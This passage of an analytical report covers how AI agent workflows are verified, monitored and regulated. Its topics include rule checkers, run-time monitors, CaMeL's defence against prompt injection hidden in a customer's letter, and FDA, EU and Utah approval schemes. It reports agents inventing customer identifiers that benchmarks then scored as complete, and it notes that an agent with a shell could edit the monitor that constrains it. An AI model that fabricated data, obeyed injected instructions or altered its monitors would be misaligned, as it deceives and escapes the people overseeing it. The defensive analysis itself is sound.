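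The proof assumes that a model can satisfy a step's postconditions whenever the preconditions hold, an assumption called LLMExec. Because this sets aside most of the usual doubts about language models, another part of the system checks after a run whether the assumption held. Lean or other software could check 1,302 of the 1,460 conditions in the test workflows, and the remaining 158 needed a model's judgement.

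For each of two tasks, the team used five models to compare three workflows that passed Lean's check with three that failed it. On 50 hard programming problems, the passing workflows solved 58.3% on average and the failing ones 43.5%. On 100 questions about AI papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%. The average difference was 11.94 percentage points. Each group had only three workflows, so one unusually good or bad workflow could account for much of the difference.

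The repairs are more convincing because they compare a workflow with a corrected version of itself. After the team fixed a gap that Lean had found in one programming workflow, GPT-5.2's score rose from 52% to 62% and GLM-5's from 48% to 60%. Asking a model to grade the workflows did not work as well. GPT-5.5 gave the three passing programming workflows 2, 0 and 8 points, and the three failing ones 4, 5 and 8.

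A proof assistant can therefore find gaps between steps that both people and models overlook, but it can't make the steps themselves reliable. Workflows that passed the check still failed on about 42% of the programming problems. These experiments measured task success, not safety.

### When the rule is wrong

Like VAL, all these methods can accept a bad workflow if somebody has written the rules wrongly.

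One of Agentproof's own sample rules, `deploy -> F approve`, has this problem. Xavier and colleagues base it on the change-management requirements of SOC 2, an audit standard for service companies. The F means "eventually", so the rule requires approval after a deployment, when the change is already live. As the paper defines the automaton, it reaches the "violated" state only if a second deployment comes before an approval, so a workflow that deploys once without any approval passes.

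The shop's payment rule has gaps too. The automaton allows any number of payments after one approval. It also records only that the approval step ran, not what the supervisor decided, so a faulty workflow that went on to Pay after a refusal would still pass the check.

A rule that is too lenient is harder to notice than one that is too strict, because it doesn't block workflows that people need. When Wang and colleagues reviewed the 1,460 conditions that the model had written, they found 36 errors, all of which made the condition too weak. Correcting them didn't change which workflows passed in that experiment. But a lenient rule can be worse than no rule, because a supervisor may stop reading a workflow after seeing that the checker approved it.

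Having models write the rules makes such errors harder to notice. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck of the whole field. It cites the Planetarium benchmark, in which models translate plain descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, the language that VAL reads. GPT-4o produced valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%.

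GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models very likely do better. Still, the gap between the two figures shows that passing a syntax check is weak evidence of a correct translation, since the check would have accepted most of the wrong ones. Clarifying questions seem to help. In a separate study of rules about order, accuracy rose from 44.4% to 86.11% when a person could resolve ambiguities, though the test differed too much from Planetarium for a direct comparison.

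The chance of an error also grows with the number of rules. If a workflow has to satisfy five rules and each has an independent 90% chance of meaning what its author intended, the chance that all five are right is 59%. At 34.2% per rule, it is about 0.5%.

A team can test its rules as it tests code, by giving the checker workflows that ought to fail. Running the checker on a sound deployment workflow with the approval step removed would have exposed the faulty deployment rule at once. Dantas and colleagues also suggest translating a requirement twice and using a program to search for a case that the two versions treat differently. A person who knows the requirement can then judge that case. For example, a shop manager may not understand the formulas but can easily say whether "approve, pay, pay" should be allowed. This method fails if both translations contain the same mistake.

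### How far the review supports these methods

Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in late May 2026, screened 71 records and kept 38 studies. None of the studies gave sound guarantees before execution for plans that an agent assembles as it goes. A guarantee is sound if a plan that passes the check can't break the rule it was checked against. Methods like Agentproof's need the finished graph, while monitors used during the run can check an action only after the agent proposes it. The model-checking and monitoring systems in the review also handled short plans, typically of 5 to 30 actions.

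One person selected the studies. In September that reviewer and two co-authors independently screened the 37 results of a repeated search. All three agreed on 32, which suggests that the selection criteria were fairly clear. But the repeated search also turned up ten relevant studies that the first search should have found, so a finding that no included study did something doesn't establish that no study did.

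The review rates its evidence with GRADE, a scale from medical research. It rates two of its nine main claims Moderate and seven Very Low, the lowest grade, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The Very Low claims include the Planetarium percentages and Agentproof's detection of faults in under a second. These ratings are generous, because Dantas and colleagues started every claim at High, whereas GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at Low.

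These ratings are a good reason not to rely on the exact percentages. The claim that plans assembled as they run lack the guarantee is easier to believe, because nobody can search a graph that doesn't exist yet.

### Templates and growing graphs

Dantas and colleagues propose verifying a template once and then checking only that each generated workflow is an instance of it. They compare this to generic code, which a compiler checks once and programmers then use with many types of data.

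The shop's template could be Look up, a free slot, Approve, Pay and Record. A model could fill the slot with any number of steps that only read or translate information, such as looking up the delivery status or translating the customer's letter. The original proof still holds because the automaton tracks only approvals and payments. The checker therefore only has to confirm that the fixed steps are unchanged and that the slot contains only permitted tools. It would reject a step that sends the customer a voucher.

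However, the list of permitted tools has to be right, because a shell command in the slot could do anything its credentials allow, including making a payment. A template also can't cover every task, so the shop would have to send unusual complaints to a person or write new templates for them.

GraphFlow's approved diagrams already work much like templates with parameters. Flandre and colleagues suggest a public registry of reusable blocks, in which reviewers would label each block experimental, reviewed or benchmark-validated. But no study in the review shows that instances of a verified template keep its guarantee when an agent generates them as it works.

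The other proposal suits agents that choose each step after seeing the previous step's result. The checker adds every new step to the graph and carries the automaton's state forward. If an agent revises its plan after an error, the checker can search the new plan from the current step and state. A plan made after the supervisor's approval could then go straight to Pay. If the new plan changes the amount, the automaton should return to "waiting", because the supervisor approved a different amount.

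The checker can enforce prohibitions on a growing graph, since it can refuse a payment for as long as the automaton is waiting. But it can't guarantee that a required step will happen later. If a rule requires the agent to record every payment, the agent may pay and then stop before recording it. With a complete plan, the checker could at least confirm in advance that a recording step follows the payment.

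## A trusted monitor around an untrusted component

A checker that refuses forbidden steps while an agent works is a simple run-time monitor. Aviation goes further with run-time assurance, in which a simple trusted monitor watches an untrusted component and takes over before the system crosses a safety limit. Its best-known use is protecting fighter aircraft from pilot error.

### The last moment to pull up

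Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they black out in a hard turn or become disoriented. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The US Air Force's research laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent these crashes.

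The system has one escape manoeuvre, which is to roll the aircraft upright and pull up hard. It keeps predicting the path the aircraft would take if the escape began at that moment, and compares this path with a stored terrain profile. The pilot keeps control as long as the predicted path clears the ground by a margin. Otherwise, the software takes over, flies the manoeuvre and hands control back.

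Auto GCAS waits that long to act because pilots often fly low on purpose. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation blog, describes false alarms from an earlier system that could only warn the pilot, and pilots tend to ignore a system that interrupts them needlessly. Auto GCAS also works regardless of why the aircraft is diving, so it would respond the same way to an unconscious pilot and a faulty autopilot.

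Air Combat Command reports that the system performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. By the 3/*n* rule, that puts the failure rate below about 0.2% in similar conditions. The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014. According to Lockheed Martin's head in Israel, it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft by December 2026 (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026).

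A count of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent, so it doesn't give a success rate. The Air Force Research Laboratory says in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system can prevent 98% of these F-16 deaths, but the laboratory helped build the system. Auto GCAS also prevents only collisions with the ground. Avoiding other aircraft takes a second system, and the developers have combined the two, presumably because a fighter that pulls up from the ground could climb into another's path.

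### When the backup must take over

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial that uses Auto GCAS as an example, describes the general design. A primary controller does the useful work and needs no assurance of its own, a backup controller only keeps the system safe, and a monitor determines when to switch between them. Engineers call this arrangement Simplex.

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the standards body ASTM, applies the idea to aircraft. It presents run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function at design time. The monitor and backup must still be assured, but ASTM leaves the required level to a safety assessment.

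The monitor has to switch while the backup can still save the system. Let *S* be the set of safe states, such as all positions above the ground, and let *β*(*t*, *x*) be the state *t* seconds after the backup takes over in state *x*. The recoverable states are those from which the backup keeps the system safe for ever:

*R* = {*x* : *β*(*t*, *x*) ∈ *S* for all *t* ≥ 0}.

If the monitor checks every Δ seconds, it may leave the primary controller in charge only when

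Reach(*x*, Δ) ⊆ *R*,

where Reach(*x*, Δ) contains every state the primary controller could bring about before the next check. A system that starts in *R* then stays safe. If the check passes, the system will still be in *R* at the next check. If it fails, the backup takes over from a state in *R*. The argument assumes nothing about the primary controller except a limit on what it can do in Δ seconds.

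Take a cart that moves towards a wall at speed *v*, with the wall *d* metres away. The backup brakes at *b* metres per second squared, so it needs *v*²/2*b* metres to stop. An untrusted controller can accelerate by at most *a*. In the worst case it does so until the next check, and the condition becomes

*v*Δ + ½*a*Δ² + (*v* + *a*Δ)²/2*b* ≤ *d*.

With *v* = 10, *a* = 2, *b* = 5 and checks every half second, the left side is 5 + 0.25 + 12.1 = 17.35 metres. The monitor must brake if the wall is closer than that, even though the cart could stop in 10 metres at its current speed. A monitor that checked only the current braking distance would let the controller continue with the wall 12 metres away. Half a second later, the cart could be moving at 11 metres per second with 6.75 metres left, and it would need 12.1 metres to stop.

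This monitor uses a formula worked out in advance, whereas Auto GCAS predicts the escape manoeuvre anew each time, which suits varied terrain. A less intrusive monitor adjusts the controller's command without taking over. At 17 metres, it would only need to reduce the acceleration from 2 to about 1.7.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the numbers in it. If a wet floor limits braking to 2.5 metres per second squared, a cart that starts braking 17 metres from the wall hits it at almost 4 metres per second, even though the monitor has done exactly what its designers specified.

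### Guarding the AI or assuring it

Bloomfield and Rushby argue for applying this design to AI in general. Strong assurance requires understanding how a component works, which they consider infeasible for machine learning because its behaviour comes from training and its workings are opaque. They therefore place as little trust as possible in the AI component and assure the guards around it. Engineers have long treated bought-in software of unknown quality similarly.

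As a rough calculation of the benefit, suppose an AI controller does something dangerous once in 1,000 hours and the guard fails to stop it once in a million times. If these failures are independent, a dangerous action gets past the guard about once in a billion hours, which is the target for catastrophic failures of commercial aircraft. About 3,000 hours of testing without a dangerous action would support the controller's figure, while verification of a simple guard would have to support the guard's. If an update makes the controller act dangerously ten times as often, a dangerous action still gets past the guard only about once in 100 million hours.

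The weak point of this approach is the assumption that the guard and the component it monitors fail independently. A self-driving car's guard has to locate other vehicles, which usually takes machine learning. If the guard and the driving software tend to miss the same cyclists, their failure probabilities can't simply be multiplied. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such guards need some AI and propose guarding them in turn with simpler or different systems, until the last layer is conventional software. They also note that a guard needs well-defined safety requirements to detect violations.

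The opposite approach is to assure the learned component itself. AMLAS, the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, sets out six stages for building a safety case for the component: scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. The second stage turns a general requirement into a testable one. For example, if a car has to detect pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away, the testable requirement might be that the box it draws around each pedestrian is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits.

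Assuring a component directly is compatible with putting a trusted monitor around it. Under AMLAS, a component needs less assurance if conventional software provides a backup, and Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum between the two approaches. But AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples before they go into service. A pedestrian in an image can be labelled with a correct bounding box, but a complaint rarely has one correct sequence of tool calls to use as a label. The monitor is therefore the more practical place to start for agents that compose their own workflows.

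### Certificates with conditions

Rushby took the idea further in *Runtime Certification* (2008). Certifiers normally want to see the finished system, but some systems get their final form only when somebody connects the parts or the software adapts itself. He proposed leaving part of the assurance case open until then. People would write the argument in advance, and monitors would check some of its claims during operation.

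Schneider and Trapp developed a related method in *Conditional Safety Certification of Open Adaptive Systems* (2013). Each component carries a certificate that guarantees certain properties if certain conditions hold. Suppose a farmer connects a baler to another maker's tractor so that the baler can control the tractor's speed. The tractor's certificate might guarantee safe braking if every speed command arrives within a tenth of a second, and the baler's certificate might guarantee that timing. When the machines connect, software compares the certificates and allows automatic control only if the guarantees satisfy the conditions.

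An agent's tools could carry certificates too. A payment tool's certificate might guarantee that no order gets two refunds, provided every request has the order's unique number. Software could check that condition even for a combination of tools that nobody had foreseen, but it couldn't check a condition that the tool's maker had forgotten to state.

### Rules on an agent's tool calls

The simplest monitors for agents apply rules to tool calls. In AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun introduced in 2025, each rule specifies a triggering event, conditions to test and a response. The shop could write a rule that runs whenever the agent calls the payment tool. If the amount exceeds 200 euros and the record shows no approval, the monitor withholds the payment and asks a supervisor. A rule can also stop the agent, run a corrective action or make the model reconsider.

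An ordinary program applies the rule, so the model can't persuade it to make an exception. But a rule that checks each call separately would accept ten refunds of 190 euros. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends adding monitors that check the whole sequence of calls so far. It also stresses that such a monitor needs reliable records of where data came from. A payment to the right customer and one to an account number from a forged letter may look identical as tool calls.

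CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), tracks exactly that. Its target is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads. It works in four steps:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. When the program has to extract something from untrusted text, it calls a second model, which has no tools.
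3. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy that people have written.

A customer's letter containing the sentence "send the refund to this account" can't add a payment to the program, because the first model never reads the letter. If the program takes an account number from the letter, the label shows its source, and a policy can require account numbers to come from the order database. The letter can still mislead the second model, for example about whether the goods arrived broken.

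CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The gap is partly because some tasks, such as "do what this e-mail asks", depend on instructions in the data, and a program written before anyone has read the e-mail can't include those instructions.

### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) has become known for reporting a much larger penalty from monitoring. It tested agents on τ-bench, a benchmark in which they handle customer service for an airline and an online retailer. The agents must follow written rules, such as checking a customer's identity before changing an order. A task counts as a safe success only if the final database is correct and the agent broke no rule.

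The team used two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the strictest set-up, the same model also acted as planner and as verifier, with the rules in the verifier's prompt. If the verifier rejected an action, the agent could revise it. After three rejections in a turn the action went ahead anyway, although fewer than 1.5% of the episodes with a verifier reached that point. The results were:

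| Model and domain | No verifier: completed | No verifier: completed safely | Verifier with rules: completed | Verifier with rules: completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The study's table shows that almost no task ended safely even without a verifier. The usual summary, which Dantas and colleagues repeat in their review, is that blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings. This makes it sound as if blocking caused the low success. Both figures come from the study, but the 94% is from a single setting, GPT-OSS-20B in retail.

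The unsafe results came mainly from models making up identifiers. In one retail task, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345. The system accepted this, and the benchmark scored the task as complete. An audit found invented identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes. That is hard to reconcile with the verifier stopping 94% of violations, unless it failed to detect invented identifiers that looked plausible. Sah and colleagues recommend a program that rejects any identifier the agent hasn't obtained earlier in the session, an approach that resembles CaMeL's tracking of sources.

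The paper also stresses how rarely blocked agents recovered, but these agents completed few tasks even when nothing interrupted them. Episodes with a rejection and no technical error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for episodes with neither. The clearest drawback was extra computation, since planning and verifying used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes).

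Dantas and colleagues found no independent replication and gave the result their lowest certainty rating. In the nearest later test, *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) ran four newer models on the updated τ²-bench. Without a guard, the models safely completed 28% to 52% of the airline tasks and 20% to 47% of the retail tasks. The two studies defined violations differently, but figures below 5% don't hold for agents in general.

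Adding AgentSpec raised safe completion for three of the four models on airline tasks and lowered it for all four on retail tasks. For three models, the retail drop was only one or two tasks out of 114. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was ten tasks, which may be a real effect of blocking.

Soteria verifies a plan before the run, monitors every call, and shows the agent the plan's remaining steps when it blocks a call. With Soteria, Opus safely completed 88% of the airline tasks and 90% of the retail tasks, and no model broke a rule. The lack of violations is less impressive than it sounds because the monitor enforced the same rules used for scoring, and the team corrected and added rules while auditing the results.

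In a test that added Soteria's parts one at a time, adding the monitor to the verified plans raised safe completion on airline tasks from 50% to 60% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% for Gemini 3 Flash. Blocking seems to do less harm when the agent has another permitted route. On the two customer-service benchmarks, Soteria cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much per task as running the model without a guard.

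### Finding a safe state for an agent

The cart's monitor works because standing still is safe, the brakes can always stop the cart in time, and the distance to the wall can be measured. AI agents doing office work often have none of these advantages.

Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can do harm. Suppose an agent changing a traveller's flight cancels the old booking, and the monitor then blocks the new one because the fare breaks a rule. If the agent stops there, the traveller has no flight. Under the formal condition, the monitor should have allowed the cancellation only if the agent could still finish the change or restore the booking afterwards. The monitor can determine this by checking the whole plan, but not by checking only the current call.

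Many actions are also irreversible. A fighter that pulls up unnecessarily can return to its course, but nobody can recall an e-mail that a customer has read. Sometimes the organisation can create the missing backup by delaying actions, so that any still waiting can be cancelled. Railway delayed deletions by 48 hours, and the shop could hold every refund for a day before the bank receives it.

Measurable limits are the hardest to supply. No instrument shows how close a reply is to misleading a customer, but money is easier to measure. The shop could allow at most 5,000 euros in refunds between reviews by a person. If *U* is the total paid since the last review and *r* is the next refund, the monitor allows the refund only if *U* + *r* ≤ 5,000. Without the monitor, an agent that issued thirty 190-euro refunds an hour could lose 45,600 euros in eight hours. The monitor would allow the first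 26 and queue the rest for a person.

That limit holds for any sequence of steps the agent composes, as long as every payment passes through the monitor and the agent can't alter the monitor. Pilots can't rewrite Auto GCAS in flight, but an agent with a shell might be able to edit a monitor on the same machine. The running total should therefore be on a separate machine that the agent's credentials can't access.

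## Approving systems that change after approval

An online shop can add a monitor to its refund agent without anyone's permission, but a company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell software that reads X-rays. If that software will change later, the regulator must decide whether to approve the finished product, a procedure for changing it, or a list of things it may do. US and EU rules now include all three approaches, which would have very different consequences for an agent that composes a new workflow for every task.

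### Changes the maker describes in advance

A manufacturer that makes a significant change to a medical device normally has to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. This is tolerable for a pump that changes every few years, but slow for a model that its maker wants to retrain every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker submit future changes together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, how they will be developed, tested and introduced, and their likely impact.

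For example, the plan for software that marks possible fractures on X-rays might state that the maker will retrain it on images from two new brands of scanner. Before anyone has seen a result, the method would specify the test images, the share of fractures the new version must find, and what happens if it falls short. The impact assessment might note that better results on the new scanners could come with more false alarms on the old ones. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without another application.

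The FDA therefore approves the device, a list of planned changes and the procedure for testing them. As with a qualified tool under DO-330, some of the confidence in later versions comes from the process that produces them. Congress authorized such plans by statute in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A change outside the plan can still require a new application, and the guidance explains when (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The guidance is not binding, so a maker may propose another way to meet the law.

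The plan has to be specific. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the previous version of the guidance, recommends that a plan contain a limited number of changes that the maker can verify and validate. A plan that allowed "any workflow the agent considers helpful" would not meet that recommendation. One that allowed "any order of these six steps in which approval comes before payment" might, because a program can check the order of the steps.

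Even then, new versions would appear unusually fast. The maker of the fracture software tests a version once, and thousands of patients then get it. An agent that composes a workflow for each customer makes a new version every time, so the planned test would have to be a checker that runs in seconds, and the FDA would mostly be approving that checker.

### When a new workflow counts as a modification

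The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk AI system goes on the market, to establish that the system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications.

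This resembles the FDA's plan, but often nobody outside the company reviews the list of foreseen changes, because companies do their own assessments for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists.

The Act doesn't mention workflows that an agent composes. The more natural reading is that such a workflow is not a modification, because the model, the instructions and the tools stay the same, and composing workflows is what the provider put the agent on the market to do. If the documentation describes composing workflows, the provider has also foreseen it.

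The Act's wording probably supports the first reading, which treats the model's reordering of a workflow as output rather than a change to the system. One can reasonably object that everyone would call it a change to the system if a programmer moved the payment ahead of the eligibility check in ordinary software. This reading also means that one general sentence in the documentation could cover an unlimited number of workflows. An assessment is therefore worth little unless it also examines which tools the agent has and which sequences something outside the model will block.

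Other changes look more like modifications, such as when the provider gives the agent a new tool or the agent saves scripts that alter how it handles later tasks. A company that buys an agent and substantially modifies it takes on the provider's duties under the Act. A shop that rewrites its agent's instructions may not expect to take on those duties.

Official guidance on agents doesn't settle how to approve systems that change after approval. According to *AI Agents Fall Under Existing AI System and GPAI Rules*, an unofficial summary of an official FAQ, agents count as AI systems and have no category of their own. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on substantial modification among those the European Commission plans to issue. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office was still developing them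 in June 2026.

The Act has been in force since 2024, but its high-risk rules do not apply yet. Arthur Cox, a law firm, reports that an agreement in May 2026 postponed the rules for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules apply from 2 August 2028, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

### Only models that stay the same

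Medicine factories in the EU follow a guide to good manufacturing practice, and Annex 22 would be its first part about AI. The draft, which was open for consultation from 7 July to 7 October 2025, allowed only static and deterministic models for critical uses. A static model does not learn while in use, and a deterministic model always gives the same output for the same input. A camera system that looks for cracked vials could qualify. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the draft ruled out adaptive and probabilistic models for these uses, including generative AI and language models. According to European Pharmaceutical Review, it did not rule out language models for other uses.

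Under this draft, approval applies to the artefact, much as it does under DO-178C. A factory could still retrain its camera system, but it would then have to test the retrained model as a new one.

The draft would probably also let a language model write a control program once, if engineers then reviewed, tested and froze it, because no generative model would run in the factory. It would still forbid a workflow composed for each task.

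Requiring a system to be static and deterministic would not rule out composition. A language model with fixed parameters and randomness switched off comes close to meeting both conditions, yet it can compose a workflow nobody has seen whenever it gets a new input. The draft excludes such models only because it names them explicitly.

That exclusion may not last. Many responses to the consultation supported allowing generative AI, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) was reassessing the exclusion when it later announced a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026. Scilife, a software vendor, reports that EMA's inspectors aimed to send a final text to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026. The annex is not binding until the Commission adopts it, and no final text had appeared by 19 October, when IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) still described it as a draft.

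### A menu of acne treatments

Utah has gone furthest towards letting AI act alone. Since October 2026, software from Nolla Health has been able to prescribe acne treatments to adults there without a doctor's visit. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the software can only choose among skin-applied treatments that people have approved in advance. It can't treat severe acne.

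Physician oversight decreases in three stages, according to the company's description quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). In the first stage, which covers the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription. In the second, which covers up to 500 patients, the software prescribes directly and a physician reviews each case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every side effect and every case the software escalates. ASCO AI in Oncology gives a slightly different schedule, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third.

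Before each new stage, the software must have agreed with physicians in 95% of cases and caused no serious adverse events, and the state must consent in writing. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

Utah has in effect accepted a menu of actions and a timetable for reducing review, without formally approving anything. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) grants "regulatory mitigation only", which means the state relaxes certain rules for 12 months. Nolla may offer only what its proposal describes, and any amendment needs every party's signature. Nolla's terms of service may not exclude liability for harm caused by the software's outputs. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027, though the state can end it sooner, as the department's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* explains.

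A state can relax its own rules but not federal ones. Law professor Sara Gerke asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether the software is a medical device and, if so, whether the FDA reviewed it before the pilot started. Some doctors were already uneasy about an earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI system renews prescriptions. The state's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) responds to a letter that 11 of the medical board's 14 members signed.

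A draft bill from 24 November 2026 would limit how widely such systems can operate. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that "meaningful review" under the draft means a clinician evaluates the specific output before it reaches the patient and can reject it. Checking only a sample, or checking afterwards, doesn't count. By that definition, only the first stage of Nolla's pilot includes meaningful review. Systems that act without it could operate only under a temporary agreement like Nolla's, and whoever controls them could be sued for malpractice, as a doctor can. The draft is for the 2027 session and has no bill number yet.

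### What 500 clean prescriptions show

By the 3/*n* rule, 100 prescriptions without an error put the error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence, and 500 put it below about 0.6%. But Nolla can move to the next stage with some disagreements, and these raise the bound considerably:

| Cases reviewed | Prescriptions the physicians disagreed with | Upper bound on the disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
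| 100 | 0 | 3% |
| 100 | 5 | about 10% |
| 500 | 0 | 0.6% |
| 500 | 25 | about 7% |

A physician's agreement with the software is an imperfect test of whether a prescription is right. Two dermatologists may treat the same mild acne differently without either being wrong, and a physician who sees the software's choice before forming an opinion may accept a treatment they would not have chosen.

The bound also assumes that later patients resemble the first ones, that each case is independent, and that the software stays the same. The first patients volunteer for a new app, and they may take better photographs or describe their symptoms more carefully than later ones. If the company changes the model after 300 cases, the count, strictly speaking, starts again.

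Detecting rare harms takes far more cases. If one patient in 1,000 has a serious reaction, there is a 61% chance that none of 500 patients will have one. The first two stages could also miss a harm that takes six months to appear, because they may be over in twelve weeks.

The third stage gives weaker evidence about any single month. Suppose the software writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and a physician finds no errors in a sample of 100. That again shows only that the error rate is likely below about 3%, so about 30 of the 1,000 prescriptions could still be wrong. The review of every side effect helps, but it won't catch a useless cream that a patient stops using without telling anyone.

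Utah can tolerate these limits because a bad acne cream rarely does lasting damage and patients can message a physician at any time. The numbers would not justify the same stages for insulin. Another Utah Department of Commerce pilot uses more cases. The first 250 are reviewed in advance, with over 98% agreement, and the next 1,000 are reviewed afterwards, with over 99% agreement, followed by monthly samples.

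### The refund agent under each rule

None of these four rules would actually require approval for the shop's refund agent. Refunds are not medicine, and they are not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, although the Act does require the agent to tell customers that they are dealing with AI. But suppose the shop treated refunds as critical and adopted each rule in turn:

| Rule | A new workflow for the next customer | A new tool for issuing vouchers | The supplier updates the model |
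|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | Allowed if it is within the plan and passes the planned test | New application, unless the plan included it | Allowed if the plan included it and the new model passes its tests |
| AI Act | Probably not a modification | New assessment if it was unforeseen and affects compliance or purpose | The same |
| Draft Annex 22 | Forbidden | The shop would have to freeze a workflow first, then test it with the tool | No effect on a workflow that is already frozen |
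| Utah's pilot | Allowed only if it is on the menu | Amendment signed by all parties | Depends on whether the proposal fixes the model |

The last column is a problem for a shop that rents its model. If the supplier can replace the model overnight, the shop can't test the new one first, and the FDA's approach doesn't work. The shop would need a contract that keeps the old version available until it has tested the new one.

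Utah's menu approach also works less well for refunds than for acne treatment. Nolla's software picks one complete treatment, which a dermatologist can judge in advance. If the shop's menu lists tools, the agent can still combine them badly, as with the repeated 190-euro refunds. To prevent that, the menu would have to list complete workflows, as GraphFlow's library of approved diagrams does, but the agent would then be choosing a workflow instead of composing one.

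Staged oversight has another weakness in a shop. Acne patients have little reason to trick the software, but dishonest customers will look for requests that the agent handles badly and repeat them. The first 500 refunds are poor evidence of what will happen once a method of cheating has spread, so the shop should keep a limit on total payments after reviews become less frequent.

### Whether to forbid composition in critical uses

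The best argument for a ban is that it keeps the process fixed, so engineers can read it, test exactly what will run and find out afterwards which version made a faulty batch. If each task gets a new workflow, testing gives only an average failure rate, and a rate of one in 1,000 is little comfort if that one failure sends contaminated medicine to thousands of patients. A checker can catch only violations of rules that somebody has thought to write.

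A ban is also easy to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a model is frozen by comparing two files. Few inspectorates have the expertise to judge whether a change plan or a checker is good enough, and companies would have an interest in describing their plans as broadly as possible. A regulator can also relax a ban later more easily than it can withdraw a technology that factories already depend on. A factory that makes the same tablet every day loses little from a ban, because it wants the process to stay the same.

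Many respondents to the consultation on Annex 22 argued that it should not prohibit a technology outright. GMP Publishing reports that they preferred rules based on how critical a use is and what it is for. Their argument is partly self-interested, since some of them presumably want to use or sell the technology, but it has merit because the harm depends on what a workflow can do and whether anybody can undo its actions. A language model that chooses among five reversible actions, each of which a checker has to accept, may well be safer than a frozen program with access to everything.

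Freezing a model is also risky because the conditions it is used in change, as with the software that predicts deaths in intensive care. If every correction needs a new approval, a company may leave a known fault in place for months. The FDA introduced change plans largely to avoid such delays.

A ban can also push composition into places with weaker controls. If a factory may use a language model only to draft instructions that an employee approves, that control depends largely on how carefully the employee reads them. In Anthropic's experiment with coding sessions, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command. An instruction that an employee approves without reading gets less scrutiny than one that passes an automatic check.

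These objections are stronger against a permanent ban than against an initial one. Nobody has yet shown that a checker's rules cover the ways a composed process could ruin a batch in a medicine factory, and a company that wants an exception should have to show this first. Utah's draft bill does roughly this by keeping autonomous systems under temporary agreements while evidence accumulates. An exception would make the most sense where following a fixed procedure is itself dangerous, for example after an equipment failure that no written procedure covers. Even then, the agent should choose only among actions that the operators can stop or reverse.
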